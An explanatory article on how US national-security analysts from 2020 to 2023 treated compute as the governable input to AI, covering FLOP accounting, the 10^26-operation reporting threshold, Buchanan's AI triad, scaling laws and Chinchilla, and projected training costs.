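# Compute as the governable input of AI in US national-security analysis, 2020 to 2023

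## What is compute, and how is it counted?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the chips that supply it. Engineers usually list it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to modern AI. Between 2020 and 2023, analysts at several US national-security think tanks argued that compute was the input governments could count, trace and restrict. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

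Three of these think tanks come up repeatedly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security, according to its profile in Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021). RAND is a much older non-profit research institute that works for the US and allied governments. It has studied the military side of AI since the 1950s, according to RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defense and foreign policy that was already publishing advice on international norms for military AI in 2020 (CNAS 2020).

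### Training, parameters, tokens and chips

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of finding good values for these parameters.

Training a language model works roughly like this. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, at each position, the probability of every possible next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with further batches of text until the developer's budget or data runs out.

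A text has somewhat more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted a collection of about 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The standard worked example is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). It has 175 billion parameters, and its training processed 300 billion tokens of text, counting repeats. The dataset contained about 500 billion tokens, but training drew more often on the sources that Brown and colleagues considered better, covering the Wikipedia text 3.4 times and less than half of the general web pages.

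Nearly all the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, and many of these calculations can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip companies first designed for drawing images on screens, are good at this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the current era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training on GPUs. The paper uses "AI chips" to mean the high-end descendants of those processors in data centers.

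A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so Brown and colleagues split GPT-3 across many Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. After training, the parameters stay fixed and people use the model, often running many copies at once. This stage is called inference, and the compute it uses is separate from the compute used for training. The October 2023 threshold concerned training.

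### An amount of work and a speed

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Some chips also do AI arithmetic on whole numbers, so the 2023 order counted "integer or floating-point operations" together.

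FLOP measure an amount of computing work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed, just as kilometers measure distance and kilometers per hour measure speed. A training run takes a certain number of operations however fast the machine is, so a faster machine finishes the same run sooner.

*Compute* can mean either an amount of computation or the speed at which it is done. Many technical papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which differ only in the capitalization of the last letter. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) discusses this confusion in an appendix, along with a second one about how to count operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in one step. Chip makers count this as two operations, while papers on computer vision tend to count it as one. The 2021 paper therefore doubled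 the figures it took from the vision literature.

Another common unit in research papers is the petaFLOP/s-day. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it measures an amount, even though its name contains a rate.

In September 2024, an Associated Press report on how regulators decide which AI systems need oversight confused total operations with operations per second. The report, published by KSL in Utah as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* and by The Star in Malaysia as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, said that companies must report a model trained on "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second". KSL's version also gave this as 100 septillion calculations each second. The correct threshold is 100 septillion calculations in total, over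 the whole training run. A machine running at the reported speed would complete GPT-3's training in about three thousandths of a second.

The order also contains a speed, which may have added to the confusion. In the text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, one clause deals with foreign customers who rent computers from American cloud companies. It covers a model that needs more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

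No cluster runs at its peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and software adds delays. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent of peak speed for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent, a run that would take 11.6 days at peak speed takes about 29.

One of the two ways to count training compute, which requires knowing the hardware, is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses 30 percent for that share when a developer has not published a better figure. If the true share was 40 percent, using 30 percent makes the total a quarter too low.

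### Six operations per parameter per token

The other way of counting needs no knowledge of the hardware. For a language model, training compute is approximately

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 in the standard estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) comes from counting the operations that one parameter requires as the model processes one token. Kaplan and colleagues set out this reasoning in January 2020, and Brown and colleagues repeated it for GPT-3 a few months later.

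1. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations.
2. In the backward pass, the training program traces the error back through the network. It needs to know how the error would change with each parameter, and also how it would change with each intermediate value that one layer of the network hands to the next. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, which makes 4 more operations.

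Training a language model takes about 6 floating-point operations per parameter for each token, about three times as many as running the model on that token.

For GPT-3, the estimate is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10^23. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a little over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

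The same quantity reached policy readers in another form. Majalla's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* is a reprint of a 2020 essay for *Foreign Affairs* by Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, and it puts GPT-3's training at the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day. A quadrillion is 10^15, so this is 3,640 petaFLOP/s, and

3,640 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23.

The two answers match, but that is no evidence that either is right. Brown and colleagues also report 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, and they calculated the figure by dividing the total from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule by 8.64 × 10^19, rather than measuring it in Microsoft's data center. The run did not last a day. A petaFLOP/s-day is a unit of total work, so a cluster with an effective speed of 3,640 petaFLOP/s would finish in one day, and a cluster with a tenth of that speed would need ten.

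Even careful writers sometimes left out the unit of time. In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan describes the computers that trained GPT-3 as working for days and "performing quadrillions of calculations". The run took roughly 300 million quadrillion calculations in total, and quadrillions per second would have been about right as a rate.

### What the rule leaves out

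Some of the omissions are small. Language models of this kind use a mechanism called attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, and part of that work grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues left this part out because it is minor in wide models. With GPT-3's dimensions, their formula puts it at about 1.4 percent of the total. Brown and colleagues put attention at typically under 10 percent.

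The rule also leaves out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that this biases estimates for small models, but that the rule holds for very large ones. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses a longer formula with separate terms for text length and vocabulary, and it keeps the 6 at the front. These differences would not matter much for a model near a legal threshold, where a few percent rarely changes the outcome.

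The count can also be off by a large factor because the rule assumes that every parameter is used for every token. That was true of GPT-3, but not of T5, an earlier Google model that uses only half its parameters for each token, so Brown and colleagues counted 3 operations per parameter for T5 and 6 for GPT-3. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in all and 13 billion active per token. The rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations for it if N is the active count, but about 4 × 10^25, some thirty times too many, if N is the total.

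The total also depends on which computing is included. The tokens in the rule are normally those of the main training run, or pretraining. Developers then train the model further to make it follow instructions or reason better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) left this further training out of its estimates, on the grounds that its compute was hard to estimate and only a small fraction of the main run's. That was reasonable for the models of the time.

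By 2026 researchers had begun to count the later stages of training separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the better ones, it counts 8 operations per parameter for each token the model generates, or 10 if a second copy of the model serves as a reference. None of these totals include the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final run.

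A developer can work out its own model's pretraining compute with a short calculation, and an outsider can usually estimate it to within a modest factor if the developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens. A regulator still has to decide which runs to add together.

### Timeline, 2018 to October 2023

- 2018: OpenAI publishes an analysis in which the compute behind leading AI projects doubles every 3.4 months from 2012 onward; Montreal AI Ethics Institute sets it beside a later estimate of 5.7 months for the period to 2022. Tim Hwang writes what Sastry and colleagues regard as one of the first accounts of why compute matters for governing AI.
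- 2018: The Trump administration presses the Netherlands to block the export to China of a $150 million chip-making machine, as Buchanan's essay in Majalla recounts.
- January 2019: CSET opens.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws, which link a language model's error to its size, its data and its training compute.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues present GPT-3.
- August 2020: CSET publishes Buchanan's paper on the AI triad, which AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) still cites three years later in its opening account of what compute is.
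- March 2022: *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revises the advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. One of its methods pairs a model of GPT-3's size with 4.3 trillion tokens, about fourteen times what GPT-3 had.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- March 2023: Jason Matheny, president of RAND and earlier the founding director of CSET, testifies on AI before a Senate committee.
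- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists as Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI.

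## How did AI come to be described as data, algorithms and compute?

In the late 2010s, policy debate about AI centered on data and algorithms. People often called data "the new oil", and Buchanan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the comparison had spread from technology marketing to presidential primaries. The comparison led to a simple view of competition between the United States and China, in which China would have the most of AI's main ingredient because it had the most people producing data on phones and websites. In a McKinsey interview, Michael Chui described this argument to Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, as one of the myths Ding's work had challenged.

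In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding set out the reasons people gave for a Chinese advantage. Chinese technology companies collected large amounts of user data under fairly loose privacy rules and often shared the data with government agencies. One consultancy expected China to hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI and thought China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses in other areas.

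Ding doubted this. In January 2018 the Chinese government issued a standard on personal information that one analyst considered stricter than the European Union's rules. China also restricted the movement of data across its borders, which protected Chinese companies at home but made it harder for them to pool data with anyone else.

### Ding's test of the data advantage

Ding also tried to quantify four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector), using proxy measures for each. He expressed each measure as a share of the world total, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

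| Driver and what Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: semiconductor market share, funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data: mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms: AI experts, conference presentations | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector: AI companies, investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. To test Lu's view, Ding asked how much more weight data would need for the two countries to come out equal. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the totals match when

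20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6,

which gives *w* ≈ 5.2. Ding's text says "over four times", which is a little low for his own figures. He multiplied data by 2.29 and divided everything else by 2.29, and the ratio between the two is 2.29 squared.

The inputs to this calculation are rough, as Ding acknowledged. The number of phone users is a weak measure of data because it doesn't reflect what the data describe or whether they are labeled. The semiconductor figure covers all chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. But the test made the claim about data more precise. Anyone who thought data put China level with the United States had to believe that data mattered about five times as much as either chips or research. Ding also cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about which inputs mattered most.

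### The three-part list before 2020

In CSET's paper, Buchanan wrote that computer scientists had long studied machine learning by dividing it into data, algorithms and compute. This division had reached the US government by 2016, when the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributed recent progress to big data, better algorithms and more powerful computers. In 2018 VentureBeat's *Computing power is shaping the future of AI*, a news report on OpenAI's study of the growth in compute, grouped the same three together.

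These accounts used the list of data, algorithms and compute to explain why AI had improved. Hwang (2018) objected in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that policy writers then paid little further attention to computing power. He noted that the White House report mentioned it only in passing, as something that had set off the recent advances. Hwang thought that the kind of chip, who made it and where it was made would affect who could use AI and who could control it.

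His most important point for the debate about data was that compute could sometimes replace it. He gave two main examples:

- In simulation learning, a robot arm practices in a virtual world instead of a real one. It can attempt far more grasps than a laboratory would have the space, power or maintenance staff for.
- In self-play, a program generates its own training examples by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi this way without any records of human games.

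Hwang added that researchers were learning to automate the design of neural networks, so compute might also make up for a shortage of skilled engineers. He acknowledged that a simulation has to resemble the real task closely enough, which is easier for a robot arm than for an ecosystem or a crowd, and that self-play needs some kind of contest. Where these methods work, though, a country with a lot of data and few good chips has less of an advantage than the oil comparison implies. The Chinese government seems to have already recognized part of the problem, since its 2017 AI plan listed a lack of high-end chips as one reason that China lagged.

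Hwang also expected hardware to be easier to monitor and control than software or data, an argument that later analysts developed at length. He warned that this might not last, because researchers were working on ways to train models on fewer examples, which could reduce the need for compute. Worries about access to chips might speed up that work.

In August 2018, Allan Dafoe, who directed the Oxford center where Ding worked, published *AI Governance*, a research agenda that cited both Ding and Hwang. Dafoe (2018) wrote that the key inputs to AI progress were plausibly compute, talent, data, insight and money. He wanted researchers to measure each one and work out an "AI production function", an economist's term for a formula that gives output from a set of inputs. The formula would help answer practical questions, such as how quickly a latecomer could buy the inputs it lacked.

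A footnote in Dafoe's agenda has a toy version that bears directly on whether data or compute matters more. Suppose that progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z).

If AI progress requires data, algorithms and compute together, and one of them is missing, then adding that input produces progress while adding more of the other two achieves nothing. The inputs are then complements, and the most important one is whichever is in short supply. Hwang's examples suggest instead that inputs can partly substitute for each other. Real AI development has some of both. Anyone who calls one input "the" key to AI therefore needs to specify for whom and when, because the scarce input for a Chinese chatbot company in 2018 may have been different from the scarce input for an American university.

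Washington think tanks were also writing about chips before the triad was named. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019), a CNAS report from February 2019, has a section on the importance of semiconductors to future AI competition and another on China's prospects in that industry.

### Buchanan's report on the triad

Buchanan's August 2020 paper for CSET was meant for policymakers without a technical background. He built it around one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three components the AI triad.

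The sentence describes machine learning, which Buchanan contrasted with expert systems, an older approach in which programmers write human knowledge into the software. His example of an expert system was Deep Blue, the chess program that IBM built with a great deal of help from grandmasters and that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples and a procedure for learning from them. For GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text and trained the model on that.

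The paper also tied the inputs to things governments can do. People develop algorithms, so under that heading Buchanan discussed visas for foreign researchers and education at home. Under compute he discussed export controls, which let a government stop companies from selling particular goods abroad. The White House had used the same three factors in 2016 but had not linked them to policy in this way.

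Buchanan was cautious about which input mattered most and treated the question as an academic one. He did include the best-known argument for compute, Rich Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, until a more general method that could use more computing power overtook it. He found the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much effort into knowledge that the general methods did not use.

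Sutton's examples include the 1997 chess match, which he interpreted quite differently from Buchanan. He argued that Deep Blue won because it searched a huge number of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had hoped a program with a more human understanding of chess would win first. Both interpretations are fair, since Deep Blue combined this search with a way of scoring positions that grandmasters had helped to tune. The same system can therefore be cited as evidence for different inputs, depending on how it is described.

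The essay is also hard to use for ranking the triad because Sutton compared compute with human knowledge that programmers write into software, and said little about data. Someone could accept his whole argument and still believe that data was the scarce input, because the general methods he favored include learning, which requires data.

### The essay in *Foreign Affairs*

That same summer Buchanan made a more pointed argument for a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs*. His essay starts from the same triad, but its subtitle gives computing power, not data, as the secret to technological dominance. He wrote that policymakers gave a great deal of attention to data and algorithms, and that China did well in both. They treated compute as a boring commodity, he said, because people take it for granted in daily life and few know how fast their laptop is.

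According to this argument, AI progress stops without fast chips because training a system takes so many calculations, and the compute used in leading projects had grown enormously since 2012. Chips had also become very expensive to make. A new factory could cost more than $20 billion, and some of its machines more than $100 million each. The United States and its allies led in most of the technology involved. China had been trying to catch up since 1977, when its planners expected to be competitive within several years, and in 2014 the government set up a large investment fund to try again. In 2020 China still imported 84 percent of its chips, and non-Chinese companies made half of the chips produced in the country.

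Buchanan concluded that the United States should consider spending more on research and restricting exports of some processors or the equipment used to make them. He also wanted Western governments to support their own chip industries and make compute affordable for university researchers, few of whom could have paid for anything like GPT-3. He compared chips with telecommunications, where he thought the United States had given up much of the industry to others, including the Chinese company Huawei.

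The essay's case for compute over data is weaker than its subtitle suggests. Buchanan ends by saying that data and algorithms are critical but mean little without compute. That is true, but the reverse is also true, so the point cannot show that compute matters more. The argument depends on a different claim, that America and its allies have a lead in compute that China will struggle to close. If China had led in chips and the United States in data, the same reasoning would have favored data. So "most important" here means most useful to American policy.

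### How far the report and the essay disagree

The two pieces share an author, a framework and the example of GPT-3, and they came out within weeks of each other. But the report describes three inputs and leaves the impression that their ranking is an academic matter, while the essay argues that Washington had been focusing on the wrong one.

The report and the essay differ less on export controls than they first appear to. In the report, Buchanan warned that controls on chips could end up building China's own industry, because Chinese buyers who cannot get foreign chips have a reason to buy domestic ones. He repeated this worry in the essay, writing that controls might have diminishing returns and that a lack of Western competition could help Chinese producers in the long run. To avoid this, he suggested concentrating on chip-making equipment, because China was less likely to be able to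 develop that on its own. The essay also has an urgency that the report lacks, because he thought the opportunity was closing.

Format probably explains some of this difference, since a think-tank primer has to be useful to readers who disagree with each other, while a magazine essay needs a thesis. Buchanan's later comments suggest that the report's caution was closer to what the evidence could support at the time. He went to work in the White House in 2021, and in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he described the central role of computing power as a hypothesis he had believed then but could not prove to anyone.

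### Other lists of inputs

Other analysts drew up different lists, both before and after Buchanan's. The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, described AI as a "stack" of six elements headed by talent. Daniels and Chang, also at CSET, wrote in 2021 that existing literature often identified four factors, including organizations that have adapted to AI. Paul Scharre of CNAS used four in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, named three in 2023 that were slightly different from Buchanan's.

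| Source | Year | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | 2018 | compute, talent, data, insight, money |
| Ding | 2018 | hardware, data, research and algorithms, commercial AI sector |
| Buchanan, for CSET | 2020 | data, algorithms, computing power |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, integration |
| Daniels and Chang | 2021 | data, AI talent, compute, AI-adapted organizations |
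| Scharre | 2023 | data, compute, talent, institutions |
| AI Now Institute | 2023 | compute, data, skilled labor |

Data and compute (or hardware) appear in every row, but the lists differ on what goes with them. Several have talent or skilled labor where Buchanan has algorithms. This is reasonable because, as Hwang pointed out in 2018, researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can download the software for using them. The scarce thing is often a person who knows how to make the methods work. Buchanan's policy tools for algorithms are visas and education, which are ways to get more such people, so his framework includes talent under the name "algorithms".

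Institutions are a bigger omission from the list of data, algorithms and compute. Daniels and Chang argued that owning the inputs would not be enough to make a country powerful once AI is widespread. In one of their historical cases, many European armies failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies even after his victories, because mass armies threatened the social order inside the military. In another, the US Air Force preferred bombers with crews to long-range missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it directly. With AI, they expected the difficulty to lie in dull work such as collecting, labeling and cleaning data from many different sensors, and testing systems that nobody fully understands.

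Daniels and Chang also showed that having compute is different from being able to use it for AI. The US Department of Energy runs some very powerful computers, but it designed them mainly for other kinds of work, and they have their own security rules. They thought that commercial cloud services might suit the government better for some AI purposes. The triad would count all of these machines as compute.

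The triad also omits deployment, the work of putting a trained model to use. The commission's "applications" and "integration" cover it, and Ding's commercial sector does to some extent. Deployment matters in a contest between countries because a state whose army and companies use a slightly worse model may gain more than a state whose better model goes unused. Similarly, according to the summary of Buchanan's 2025 interview on ChinaTalk, America's lead in compute gives it time but will disappear without energy, enforcement and adoption of AI inside the government.

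The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Buchanan's describes what goes into a machine-learning system, and three items are nearly enough for that. The longer lists describe what a country needs to benefit from AI. It would be a mistake to use the triad for the second purpose and conclude that whoever has the most chips will win. The items missing from the triad matter much less for finding out whether a particular company is training an unusually large model, since the training run uses compute and data whatever the state of the country's institutions.

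### Why the triad spread

The triad had some advantages over rival descriptions. It fit into one 13-word sentence, which Buchanan told policymakers captured everything they needed to know about the technology. It also matched what engineers already said, so an official who learned it could follow a technical briefing without having the terms explained. And each part suggested someone in government who might act on it.

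It is harder to show how much of the later usage came from Buchanan, because the three-part division is older than his paper and later writers may have picked it up from computer science. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the "other key inputs to AI (data and algorithms)" without justifying the list. The clearest sign of the reach of Buchanan's paper is its use in teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included the paper in its series of recorded core readings and released the episode in May 2024. Other readers changed the paper's list, as the AI Now Institute did when it replaced algorithms with skilled labor.

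## Did the evidence show that compute drives AI progress?

When analysts wrote that compute drives AI progress, they could have meant any of these things:

- **Correlation:** developers who use more compute tend to get more capable models.
- **Cause:** if a developer spends more compute on training a model, the model gets better.
- **Scarcity:** compute is the input in shortest supply, so more of it would speed up progress more than extra data or extra researchers would.

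Withholding chips can slow a rival only if compute causes AI progress and is hard to replace, but a correlation between compute and progress is enough for a government that only wants to know who is training the most powerful models. By 2022 there was fairly good evidence that compute caused progress. The evidence that it was hard to replace was mixed, and some of the doubts came from CSET itself.

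### How fast training compute grew

Analysts often cited a figure from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, under which chip power doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Their chart runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

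Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from a model's design when a paper gave enough detail and otherwise from the hardware, usually assuming that GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the hardware method gives 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days (two GPUs running for five and a half days) and the design method gives 0.0054 (90 passes over 1.2 million images). They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total increase is 300,000-fold.

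Most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once. Before 2014, a typical result in the chart used one to eight GPUs.

None of this measures capability. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so an important system that used little could not appear in the trend. They listed some of these separately, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. The work in that paper took only 0.089 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, and GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as much. They also wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but their chart can only show that compute rose in the same years that AI improved, when datasets and algorithms were improving too.

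Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems going back to the 1950s and found slower growth in compute.

| Period and type of system | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

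OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time implies more than elevenfold growth per year. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the gap between this and their own estimate to small samples and to fitting one trend where they saw two. Around 2016, a few rich companies began training models that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than ordinary ones. Drawing a single line from the ordinary models of 2012 to the much larger ones of 2017 makes that jump look like steady growth. The researcher Alex Lyzhov had concluded that growth stalled after OpenAI's post, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

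The doubling time for large-scale models is uncertain. The estimate is based on 16 systems, and its plausible range is about 8 to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by judgment, then found a statistical rule that fitted their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale models and the rest.

Analysts studied compute because it is easier to measure than the other two inputs, data and algorithms. That is a sensible reason to study it, but it is not evidence that compute matters more.

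### What the scaling laws measured

Better evidence came from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the researchers averaged this over a large amount of text. Even a perfect model could not reach zero loss, because text is never fully predictable.

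When they plotted loss against compute, the points followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same smaller factor:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a drop of 3.4 percent. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent. After one doubling, the loss is 1.93 and the probability is about 14.5 percent. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times.

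These returns were small but very regular. The pattern held as compute increased by a factor of about a hundred million. A developer could therefore train some cheap models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues provided much stronger support for the causal claim than a chart of famous systems does, because they changed the scale while keeping the type of network and the source of text the same. They also made networks deeper or wider without changing the number of parameters, and the loss changed by only a few percent.

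A developer cannot add compute by itself, however. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so using more requires a larger model, more text, or both. Kaplan and colleagues found that enlarging only the model or only the dataset soon brings diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent and doubling the data cut it by about 6 percent, provided that nothing else limited the model. Their results support the view that compute and data work together, and give no reason to rank one above the other.

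Loss also does not directly measure capability. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, and that researchers still had to check whether lower loss improved performance on useful tasks.

GPT-3, the best-known check on Kaplan's results, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments. Lohn and Musser (2022) noted in *AI and Compute*, a CSET brief with the same title as OpenAI's post, that GPT-3 learned to write passable program code and simple music although OpenAI had not set out to teach it either. This was persuasive as a demonstration but less useful as a measurement, because nobody had a formula for which skills would appear at which scale.

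### How Chinchilla changed the advice

Kaplan's team had also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Doubling the data reduced the loss more than doubling the parameters did, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so it made sense to put most of the extra compute into size. Developers did this with GPT-3 and several later models, which had between 175 and 530 billion parameters and were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

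In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind used more than 400 models to test the advice on dividing compute between model size and training text. One of their three methods fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. For each budget, they trained small models on a lot of text and larger models on less. The loss was high at both extremes, and the model size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. The best numbers of parameters and tokens both grew in line with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

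They also fitted a formula to all of their results, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the part of the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little training. Since compute is about 6*ND*, a 1 percent increase in *N* costs the same as a 1 percent increase in *D*. At the best split both increases must reduce the loss equally, which happens when

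αA/*N*^α = βB/*D*^β.

The fitted values imply that *N* should grow as compute to the power 0.46 and *D* as compute to the power 0.54, close to the equal exponents from the other methods.

Two features of the earlier experiments help explain the disagreement. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for these reductions in every model and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A model partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule fits the shorter run, so this method distorted the measured effect of training on less text. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

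Hoffmann's team then tried its advice at full scale. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had taken 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train on 300 billion tokens. With the same budget, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine test budgets, so the prediction had held far outside the range of the experiments. The exact numbers remain open to argument. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team had reported.

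Chinchilla strengthens the evidence that compute causes improvement, because a developer who follows the formula can predict the gains from additional compute. It also shows that compute alone doesn't determine a model's performance, since two models trained with the same amount of compute performed quite differently. Compute was still a better guide to performance than parameter count. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than GPT-3 or Gopher, but it used as much training compute as Gopher and nearly twice as much as GPT-3.

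The paper by Hoffmann and colleagues offers less support for the view that compute is the scarce input. They expected larger, high-quality datasets to play a key role in any further scaling. If large models need much more text than developers had been using, a company with plenty of chips could run short of good data.

### How long could the growth last?

Lohn and Musser asked in January 2022 what would happen if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. At Google's advertised prices, one petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million under ideal conditions, though they thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth. They then extended the trend and compared the cost of the largest training run with the costs of other large projects.

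| Date on the trend | What the largest run would cost |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | more than $450 million |
| October 2022 | as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | as much as finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | more than the Apollo program's yearly share of US GDP (about $450 billion today) |
| June 2026 | more than the whole of US GDP |

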